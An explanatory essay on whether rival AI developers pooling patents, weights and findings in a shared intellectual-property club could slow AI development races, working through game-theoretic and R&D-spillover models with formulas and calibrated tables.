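# Shared intellectual property clubs as a brake on AI development races

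## What an AI development race is, and what a shared intellectual property club would be

An AI development race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence, in which the first developer to succeed gains the most. The competitors are mostly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though governments increasingly care who wins. Researchers worry about these races because a developer who rushes has less time for safety, and an accident with a very capable system could hurt people who had no say in building it.

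An intellectual property club is one idea for weakening the pressure to race. Rival developers would give access to their patents, research findings or know-how to one another but not to outsiders. The hope is that if every member gets whatever any member discovers, nobody gains much by discovering it first, so slowing down is less risky for all of them. But firms that pool their discoveries might also make new ones faster.

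### Why developers race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies that would each prefer to develop AI carefully can still develop it carelessly, because each fears losing ground to the others. The first company to develop a product can protect it with patents or secrecy, win customers who later find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

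Some people expect the winner of an AI race to gain much more than market share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and fear of this could push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. The same reasoning applies to countries. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that a large lead by democracies over China would be "enormously advantageous".

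Being first may not be an advantage overall, because latecomers can copy the front-runner's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a literature in which these benefits often outweigh those of being first. They present their analysis as a pessimistic case that assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. A race can also have no finishing line, with companies competing indefinitely to stay at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that any developer has at a given time.

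The other half of the problem is that some of the risk falls on outsiders. When a car's brakes fail, the driver may be hurt, but so may a pedestrian who never bought the car. Askell and colleagues use this comparison to explain why AI companies will probably spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, especially harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have even less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

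Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model that separates two reasons developers hurry. The first is the contest for the prize, a reward whose winner depends on who arrives first. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Removing the second would not remove the first, because a company that had to pay for every accident it caused would still want to win the prize.

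The model also measures how much racing there is. A developer's race incentive is what it gains by moving faster than it would if all developers set their pace together. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, the same labs would take 69 months. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, because the 18 months is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fits the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to race at that speed, then uses the model to calculate how far they would slow down if they could pick a single pace in their joint interest.

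Labs that would all be better off going slower may still fail to do it. Askell and colleagues show why with a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, which means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safe and responsible development, or defect. Write *a* for what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and its rival defects, *c* if it defects and its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. A company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p* should cooperate when

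*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

With the hypothetical values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so the company should defect however much it trusts its rival. The rival faces the same payoffs, so the two companies have a collective action problem in which each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3.

Now suppose that getting ahead of a careful rival is worth less, so that *c* falls from 4 to 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. If falling behind a careless rival also hurts less, so that *b* rises from 0 to 1, any trust at all is enough. A club would have to bring about more or less these two changes.

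Besides these two, Askell and colleagues name three other things that help: more trust, a bigger gain when everyone cooperates and a bigger loss when nobody does. Their remedies include joint research, provided it complies with antitrust law and creates no security problems. In their game, companies cooperate on safety but still compete in research, which is a more modest goal than slowing the race.

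Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that two teams may both understand how hard it is to make a powerful system safe and still divert resources from safety to beat each other.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

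People played Unsafe more often after their opponent had, according to analyses that the researchers added afterwards. The effect of falling behind, which Fernández Domingos and Han put in their title, is less certain, since it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. Players also bore their own risks, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated risks to other people.

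Competition does not always reduce spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the advantage of being first drives frontier companies to spend more on research than they otherwise would. It also argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality. On this account, companies neglect the risk of rare catastrophes.

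In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. However, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has since put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027.

### What developers can share, and what they can't

Some kinds of intellectual property are worth much more to a rival than others. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing it. A patent licence therefore gives a rival permission to use the invention but no new knowledge, because the rival could already read the patent.

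Even the permission, which is a promise not to sue, may not be worth much in AI if developers aren't suing each other anyway. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, found that the big developers were collecting patents while publishing much of their research and giving away software. The companies wanted the patents largely for defence, so that they could countersue anyone who sued them. At that time, Calvin and Leung knew of no large-scale patent litigation over the broad concepts of machine learning.

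Published findings are free to everyone, so a club can affect only unpublished material, such as code and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a rival with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Their legal status is unsettled. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* leaves open whether weights require a licence, and whether the law can control them at all once someone has disclosed them. Companies license them anyway. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) released an updated licence for AI models, which the chipmaker Nvidia is adopting for several model families.

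Trade secrets are valuable information that a firm keeps confidential, such as the details of how it trains a model. Know-how is the practical skill of people who have done the work, and much of it is never written down. A company can promise to teach its know-how to a rival, but teaching takes time from the employees it can least spare. For a developer trying to keep up, weights, trade secrets and know-how are probably worth far more than patents.

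A licence does not transfer computing power or staff. Gan treats compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, as the main input of a frontier lab. A lab needs compute to serve customers, to do capability research (which makes AI systems able to do more) and to do safety research (which makes them less likely to cause harm). Chips used for one of these cannot be used for the others at the same time.

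In Gan's model, a lab's speed of progress equals the research productivity of its current AI multiplied by the square root of the compute it uses for capability research. Sharing models could equalise productivity among the members of a club, but it would not change how much compute each has. A lab with four times its rival's research compute would still advance twice as fast from the same starting point, at least until its next findings reached the rival.

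### Pools, consortia and other arrangements

One way for rivals to share intellectual property is a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together, to one another and often to outsiders. Calvin and Leung describe how eight large holders of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, formed a pool called DVD6C, which let manufacturers get a licence from the group instead of from each owner. The Shared AI License Foundation, a patent pool for AI, has existed since April 2026 and is apparently the first for large AI models, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026).

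A cross-licence is a simpler arrangement in which two or more firms let each other use their patents, usually without offering a common licence to anyone else. Google made such an agreement with the Chinese company Tencent in 2018.

Pools and cross-licences cover inventions that already exist. The members of a research consortium pay for new research together and share the results, as American chipmakers did when they set up Sematech in 1987.

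In a merged laboratory, the rivals become one organisation with one staff and one stock of chips, so they have nothing left to license to each other. OpenAI promised something close to this in 2018. Askell and colleagues quote its commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

Open publication means giving the results to everybody, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Real releases are rarely completely open, though. Gan notes that they come with a lag and that labs keep some of their research private. An arrangement can also look like a club but be open publication. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Block each donated software to a shared foundation in December 2025 (Willison, 2025), but the foundation exists to keep that software open, so it excludes nobody.

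Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once and its owner can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. An intellectual property club tries to turn research into a club good while its members go on competing. Cross-licences and consortia often fit that description. A pool fits if it turns outsiders away or charges them more. A merged laboratory doesn't fit, because its members are no longer rivals.

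Calvin and Leung suggested a similar arrangement, in which a pool of AI patents could admit only developers who keep to agreed standards, and could refuse licences for uses that its members object to, such as autonomous weapons. They were concerned with ethics rather than the speed of development.

### The claim in five premises

For a club to slow an AI race, five things have to be true.

1. Developers race because being first pays.
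2. Sharing removes that reward.
3. Members can share the things that matter with one another and keep them from outsiders.
4. Members contribute what they have, and they stay.
5. The slowing outweighs any speeding-up that sharing causes.

The first premise is about motives, and developers might have motives other than the one it assumes. A company could hurry because the harm from accidents would fall on others, or because it trusts itself with powerful AI and doesn't trust its competitors. A share in its competitors' discoveries wouldn't address that distrust, because the company objects to their having the technology at all.

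Whether sharing removes the reward depends on how much members share. If they shared everything immediately, no member could hold a lead. Partial sharing might have the opposite effect by bringing the developer that is behind closer to the leader. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to make the collective action problem worse, because each then has more to gain from not cooperating. A club that shared half of what it knew could in principle produce a closer race than no club.

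If the club successfully excludes outsiders, its members may stop racing one another, but the club as a whole can still race against competitors outside it. If exclusion fails, outsiders get the discoveries without accepting any of the obligations.

Every member of the club would like to receive everything and give little, which economists call free-riding. A member has the most to gain from hiding a discovery or leaving the club when the discovery is a major one, which is also when the club most needs that member to stay and share.

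The last premise compares sizes, so the claim could fail even if the other four premises hold. The comparison depends on the difference between effort, which is what each firm spends on research, and pace, which is how fast the technology it can use improves. A firm that gets its rivals' results for free may cut its effort and still see its pace increase. For example, if two firms would each have run the same failed experiment, sharing results lets them run it once and spend the savings on something that works.

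## How sharing every finding would remove the reward for being first

Gan gives the best formal argument that sharing would slow an AI race. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings at once, each lab would choose, for selfish reasons, the pace that suits all of them best. The proof depends on how a lab decides when to stop slowing down.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan calls the stretch of progress that takes racing labs 18 months, and labs under a common rule 69 months, the takeoff period. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over an AI system, might happen at any moment, and if it happens at one lab, it wipes out what every lab stands to gain.

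The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of this danger over the whole takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is just under 10% when *H* is 0.1 and 75% when *H* is 1.39.

Slowing down affects *H* in two opposite ways. It gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and in Gan's calibration a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds. But it also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous. The value of a month, *V*, is the net effect of one more month of delay. If *V* is 1% a month, that month takes 0.01 off *H*.

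*V* can be negative. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and no lab would want to slow down, with or without coordination. Gan's main results hold only if *V* is positive and is higher when labs do more research. Both are true in the baseline calibration, but not for every set of inputs.

In that baseline, *V* is 8.3% a month when labs use half their compute for capability research, and it falls as that share falls. A lab keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay reduces the danger enough to justify the delay.

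### When labs stop slowing down

Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Another month of delay costs them only the wait for their money, which they discount at a rate of *r* a month. One of them will win the prize of commercial leadership anyway, so delay doesn't cost them that. They slow down until

*V* = *r*.

Now let *N* labs choose separately, but hand out the prize by lottery so that speed can't win it. Each lab is responsible for 1/*N* of the total hazard. If one lab delays by a month, it reduces the total by only *V*/*N*, and it bears the whole cost *r* itself. The delay also makes its rivals safer, but it gets nothing for that, which is the hazard externality. The lab stops slowing down where *V*/*N* = *r*, or

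*V* = *Nr*.

Finally, let speed help to win the prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early counts. If the labs are level, arriving a month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning by about κ × (1/*N*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*. Call the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain π. The prize is then worth *N*π times what one lab expects to end up with. Multiplying the two gives κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, the value of a month's head start as a proportion of the lab's stake. The lab loses this as well as *r* when it delays, so it stops slowing down where

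*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan's calibration uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. With these values, a month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. The prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected payoff, so the head start is worth about 2.5% of that payoff, ten times the gain from receiving the money a month earlier.

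Putting the numbers into the last formula gives 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest, or about 8.3% a month in total. A racing lab will therefore accept another month of delay only if *V* is 33 times as high as labs under a common rule would require. The outcomes are very different:

| How the labs set their pace | They slow until *V* falls to | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
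|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choosing separately, with no contest | 0.75% a month | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Under a common rule | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan assumed the 50%. Gan also chose κ to fit the first row, so the model calculates only the other two. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the remainder after discounting and the hazard externality, and nobody measured it in the AI industry.

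Labs in Gan's model could cut their research share by a factor of about 800 and take less than four times as long, because Gan assumes compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After five years, the same share provides about a thousand times as much compute. A coordinated lab in this model mostly waits, studies safety and collects chips. Investors might not keep paying for that many chips if the labs had almost stopped improving their models, though sales of existing models could cover some of the cost.

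How much of the race the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after labs start to count all the hazard their own research adds. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination. If labs first counted all the hazard while still competing for the prize, they would spend 3.1% of their compute on capability research, with a 33% chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest after that would close only the last 39% of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. So in a less dangerous world, the contest may not be the main reason that labs go too fast.

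### What changes when everyone publishes

If every lab published every capability finding immediately, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form, all the labs would work from one shared frontier. That frontier would advance at a speed set by their average research share, and they would all reach the end of the takeoff period on the same day.

When labs share every finding, a lab that does more research moves every lab closer to the finish. Its own chance of winning the prize stays at 1/*N* however hard it works, so the labs no longer compete to be first and the term with κ drops out.

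It's less obvious why the hazard externality disappears too. Take three labs, one of which raises its research share by three percentage points. The average rises by one point. The extra danger is about the same as it would have been if the lab had done the research alone, because the lab was responsible for only a third of the total hazard then as well. But its arrival date now moves forward by only a third as much as before, because its work is averaged with everyone else's. The lab used to get all of the time saved in return for a third of the hazard. Now it gets a third of each, so it stops slowing down where *V*/*N* = *r*/*N*, or

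*V* = *r*.

If the labs shared every finding, they would follow the same rule as if somebody coordinated them. In the calibration, they would cut their average research share to 0.06% and take 69 months without anyone ordering them to.

Sharing findings therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe more than sharing money does. If the labs agreed to split the prize equally but kept their research private, they would stop at *V* = *Nr*, with twice the probability of catastrophe. Sharing findings also reduces the risk more than a pledge to go slowly, which each lab would gain by breaking. If one lab in the calibration cut its research to 0.06% alone, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57%.

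The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning in a proposed regulation that would require AI companies to set aside some compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. The group has also recommended making all AI research public under an international agreement, partly to discourage capability research.

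However, the pace that suits the labs, *V* = *r*, may not be slow. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 5%, *V* would be only 0.31% a month for labs spending half their compute on capability research, barely above the 0.25% at which even coordinated labs stop slowing down. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. The risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher, because the surveys also cover slower and safer futures. Still, labs that think the danger is small would have only a weak reason to slow down, even if they shared everything.

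### How much sharing falls short of the ideal

In practice, publication takes time. If the labs published everything three months late, a lab with a run of discoveries could stay three months ahead. In Gan's calibration, this lead multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^0.225, or about 1.25, and raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33.3% to 38.5%. That increases its expected payoff by about 8%, while getting its money three months sooner is worth less than 1%. Even with a short publication delay, labs would therefore have more reason to hurry to beat their rivals than to get their money sooner.

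A club might not have to remove the contest completely. Halving κ, so that a head start counts for half as much, would reduce the labs' research share from 50% to 8%. The takeoff period would be 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. This calculation assumes that the labs are level, so it doesn't cover a club that helps a laggard catch up with a leader.

Secret research is a more serious problem. Suppose two labs follow the coordinated pace and take 69 months, while a third secretly keeps spending half its compute on capability research and takes 18. By Gan's formulas, the third lab would have about a 96% chance of winning the prize, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 39%. Even allowing for that danger, the lab's expected payoff would be about 40% higher than if it had cooperated. The slower the honest members go, the further ahead a secret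 project can get. Gan acknowledges that publication would have to be enforced.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analysed how long a firm can hide its progress before restraint breaks down. In their model, two firms that don't share technology can each keep their AI in step with advances in safety, or race ahead and expose both firms to disaster. Each holds back as long as it sees the other holding back, and races forever if it catches the other racing. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safety advances at half the speed of an all-out race, then a firm that cheats will be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out.

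Whether that lead is worth having depends on the danger. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain restraint, however quickly they would catch a cheat. At intermediate levels, they can sustain it only if the lag before they catch a cheat is short enough to make cheating not worthwhile. Once the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long the lag. This supports Gan's concern about late publication, but it also suggests that a club's members wouldn't have to share findings instantly if they were frightened enough.

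Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could also read the published findings. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the United States, and that much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A foreign lab that used everyone else's findings and published none of its own would be in the same position as the secret project.

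Gan simplifies the sharing itself in ways that could push the result in either direction:

- Research costs a lab nothing except the danger it adds, because revenue from customers doesn't enter the payoffs. In reality a lab that does research has less compute to sell, so it would rather let the other members do the work. That would slow the club even more, though it would also make membership less attractive.
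- Labs with the same findings finish together. In reality, the lab with the most chips could train the next model first.
- The shared frontier advances with the average of the labs' research, so three labs that pool their findings go no faster than one lab working alone at the same share. A real club would probably avoid some duplicated work and get more out of the same effort. Gan's labs would respond by cutting their research further, since what they care about is the pace, but real labs might just enjoy the extra speed.

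### How sharing could make a race closer

An older model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that sharing could be dangerous. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

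A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and expect about that much. It accepts defeat as long as

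(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the laggard is less desperate, so the leader has less need to skimp on safety. Its safety level rises to 0.6, and the probability of disaster drops to 40%.

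Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, which counts in favour of a club. But sharing would also tend to shrink the lead. By the same formula, if a club halved the lead from 0.3 to 0.15 and left enmity at 1, the probability of disaster would rise from 70% to 85%. Sharing makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If it erased the lead but left any enmity, the teams would take no precautions. By contrast, Gan's labs are most careful when nobody can have a lead.

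The two models give different results mainly because they assume different things about what a developer can still do alone to get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams could know the same things and one could still win by skipping precautions. Labs in Gan's model can't do this under full sharing, because safety effort is fixed and any progress reaches everyone at once. Members of a real club would probably go on training and releasing their own AI systems, so they could still gain by rushing the last stage. If the club also gave every member the winning AI, enmity might fall to almost nothing. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would then choose full safety, and the two models' results would agree.

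They also differ on how much a small lead matters. In *Racing to the precipice*, the highest score always wins, so when two teams are close, even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. In Gan's calibration, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize.

### What members learn about each other

Members of a club would also learn how capable their rivals are, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this can be dangerous in itself. By their formulas, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 4 run no risk of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and 23% if each knows both.

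When capabilities are private, a team takes risks only if it knows it's weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Even two very strong teams will take risks when capabilities are public and they find they are close. But public information can be safer than private in the model when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference to the score.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager replaced the rule that the best score always wins with a contest of the same form as Gan's, in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise public information is safer, because a team that can see it's far behind has little reason to gamble. Their example is American missile-building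 in the 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4.

Openness would seem fairly safe if the contest were as mild as Gan's, but the two models measure leads in different units, so the comparison is loose. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect small leads to matter more as researchers become surer of what will work. If so, openness could help early in an AI race but do harm near the end.

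In all these models, developers choose once and can't react to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and openness makes restraint easier because a firm that knows it will catch a cheat quickly can risk holding back. That seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they watch one another for years and can change their plans. But openness only makes restraint possible, because if there is any lag at all, two firms that expect each other to race will both race. Under Gan's complete and immediate sharing, they would have no reason to race because neither could get ahead.

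## Why less research effort does not always mean slower progress

Gan's model leaves out the possibility that firms that pool their findings could spend less on research and still progress just as fast. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, using models of ordinary firms unrelated to AI.

Whether less research effort slows progress depends on what the club does. Members can share results or set their research budgets jointly to maximise their combined profits, and some clubs do both. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, complains that economists used the same names for sharing results and for setting budgets jointly. In the usage he adopts, members of a "research joint venture" share results but set their own budgets, while members of an "R&D cartel" set budgets jointly but share no extra results.

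### A model of two firms

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) built the standard model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product, and if they sell *Q* units in total, the price is

*P* = *a* − *bQ*.

Each unit costs firm *i*

*A* − *xᵢ* − *βxⱼ*

to make. *A* is the cost before any research, *xᵢ* is the saving that the firm's own research finds, and *xⱼ* is the saving that its rival finds. The spillover, *β*, is the share of the rival's results that the firm also gets to use, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Research that saves *xᵢ* costs γ*xᵢ*²/2, so finding twice the saving costs four times as much.

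Effort in this model is research spending. Pace is the total fall in a firm's unit cost, which is (1 + *β*)*x* when both firms find savings of *x*. The model does not include time, so pace means how far the technology advances, not how soon.

The firms first choose their research and then decide how much to sell. Once both know their costs, firm *i* makes the most money by selling

*qᵢ* = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*xᵢ* + (2*β* − 1)*xⱼ*] / 3*b*,

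and its profit is *bqᵢ*² minus its research bill.

One more unit of research adds 2 − *β* to the bracket of the firm that does it and 2*β* − 1 to its rival's. Without sharing (*β* = 0), these amounts are +2 and −1, because the firm's lower costs let it take sales from its rival. With full sharing (*β* = 1), both are +1.

A firm that sets its own budget cares only about its own bracket. It does more research until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. If both firms end up doing the same amount, that happens where

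2(2 − *β*)[(*a* − *A*) + (1 + *β*)*x*] / 9*b* = γ*x*,

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)].

Firms that set their budgets jointly also count what research does to the other firm. They add the two effects, (2 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1) = 1 + *β*, and this sum takes the place of 2 − *β*:

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + *β*)²].

So joint budgets lead to more research when 1 + *β* is greater than 2 − *β*, that is, when the spillover *β* is above one half. A firm's research then helps its rival, and a firm that looks only at its own profits does too little. When the spillover is below one half, the research does the rival more harm than good, and the two firms would rather both do less.

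The threshold is one half only if the products are identical. By Hinloopen's formula, it drops to a quarter if a rival's sales lower a firm's price only half as much as the firm's own sales do. Firms with different products can take fewer sales from each other, so they lose less by helping each other.

### Four arrangements compared

Suppose that *a* is 150 and a unit costs 50 to make before any research, so *a* − *A* = 100. Let *b* = 1 and γ = 4. The formulas then give:

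| Arrangement | Saving found by each firm | Research bill per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate budgets | 12.5 | 312.5 | 12.5 | 1,094 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 6.25 | 78 | 12.5 | 1,328 |
| No sharing, joint budgets | 5.9 | 69 | 5.9 | 1,176 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 14.3 | 408 | 28.6 | 1,429 |

When the firms share everything but keep separate budgets, each free-rides on the other, making half as many discoveries and cutting its research spending by three quarters. Each firm now uses both sets of discoveries, so its production costs fall exactly as far as they did without sharing. Someone who looked only at the budgets would wrongly conclude that the club had slowed research a lot.

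The pace is exactly the same with no sharing and full sharing because it depends on *β* only through (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*), which is 2 at both extremes and higher in between. If the firms shared half their results, their costs would fall by 14.3. So a club that shared only some results could be faster than one that shared everything or no club at all.

Joint budgets without sharing do slow progress. The firms spend less than a quarter as much on research as they did as rivals, and their costs fall by 5.9 instead of 12.5. They also earn more. As rivals, each earned 1,094, but each would have earned 1,111 if neither had done any research. Neither can stop alone, because it would lose sales to the other. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013), in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, found that firms always face this dilemma when there are no spillovers. So firms can end up in a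 race that both would like to call off, even if there is no prize for being first. Customers benefit from the race because it makes the product cheaper.

When two firms share their discoveries and also set their research spending together, the pace of progress more than doubles. Each discovery helps both firms, and they count both benefits when deciding how much to spend, so each spends more on research than it did as a rival. If they also stopped competing for customers, they would keep more of the gains from research and do even more of it, and their costs would fall by 33.3.

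The fastest arrangement in the table is also the most profitable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a club to act as a brake. Hinloopen shows that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers used here. In his more general version of the model, firms with joint budgets always earn more by sharing more, and firms never lose by cooperating on both research and sales. A club that started by sharing results would therefore have a reason to add joint budgets later, while one that started with joint restraint would have a reason to add sharing and might stop being restrained.

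### Do two laboratories' discoveries add up?

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, if two firms each find a saving of 6.25 and share what they find, both save 12.5. This assumes that the firms never make the same discovery, and that each can do the cheap early part of the research and get the rest from its rival.

In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992), Kamien, Muller and Zang added up the firms' spending instead of their discoveries. Under full sharing, each firm's costs fall as though a single laboratory had spent both budgets, with each extra dollar reducing costs by less than the last. In the example above, two shared budgets of 78 would reduce costs by 8.8 rather than 12.5.

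The firms would then spend even less, because a rival's spending would be a closer substitute for their own. Under Burr and colleagues' formulas for this model, each firm would spend 35, and costs would fall by 5.9. Costs would also fall by 5.9, as before, if the firms set budgets jointly without sharing. If they both shared and set budgets jointly, costs would fall by 12.5, the same as with no club, but each firm would spend 156 instead of 312.5.

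Kamien, Muller and Zang compared four arrangements and found the least progress when firms share results but set their own research budgets. With two firms, this arrangement only ties for the least progress, but it has the smallest budgets of the four.

These comparisons assume that nothing leaks between firms without a club. If a fifth of each firm's spending helped its rival anyway, costs would fall by only 11.1 without a club, and a club that both shared and coordinated would be somewhat faster. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) describes the general result that prices are lower when firms both share and coordinate than when they do only one or neither. AI developers already learn a good deal from each other's publications, so the comparison with some leakage is probably more relevant.

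Economists have argued about which model is right. *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers* (Amir, 1998) argued that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is invalid when spillovers are large. *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D* (Amir, Jin and Troege, 2008) proposed that a sound model should show the same budget achieving more in one laboratory than in two independent ones that learn only part of each other's results. Models that add up spending broadly pass this test, while those that add up discoveries generally don't.

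In the example, two laboratories that spend 78 each and share their results reduce costs by 12.5, while one laboratory that spends the whole 156 reduces them by only 8.8. If that were true, any firm could make its research more productive by splitting its laboratory in half and having the halves share results.

Hinloopen kept the older model and doubted that the criticism would lead to fundamentally different results. He's right about the threshold for joint budgets, which is one half in both models. But the models' results for full sharing differ by a factor of two when budgets are separate, the arrangement most like the club. In the published version of his paper, Amir (2000) found that changing the older model's research costs would make the two models' outcomes agree. According to Burr and colleagues, the change is to multiply the cost of research by 1 + *β*, which doubles it under full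 sharing.

For AI, the choice between them depends on how much the developers' work overlaps. Take two labs that share everything and spend as much as before:

- If they would have discovered the same things, sharing adds nothing to either's pace. Gan's model works as though this were so.
- If sharing is like putting both budgets into one laboratory, the pace goes up by a factor of about 1.4.
- If their discoveries are all different and all useful to both, the pace doubles.

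Labs building much the same model by much the same methods are probably closer to the first two cases. A lab that is good at gathering data and another that is good at making chips run efficiently could be closer to the third. A club of labs with different strengths is therefore more likely to speed up AI than a club of near-identical rivals.

How much people free-ride when given the chance also matters. Goeree and Hinloopen (2005), in *Cooperation in the Classroom*, turned Kamien, Muller and Zang's model into a game in which pairs of sellers first paid for research that lowered their costs and then chose how much to sell. Theory predicts that each seller will invest 18.4 units with no sharing and separate budgets, 1.8 with sharing and separate budgets, and 9.2 with sharing and joint budgets.

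Players did invest less when they shared results but chose their investments separately. A group of mostly Dutch officials, many from the competition and telecoms regulators, invested significantly more when they could also agree on how much to invest. The amounts often differed from what the theory predicted, so the game is better evidence that people free-ride than of how much they free-ride.

### Adding a prize and a shared danger

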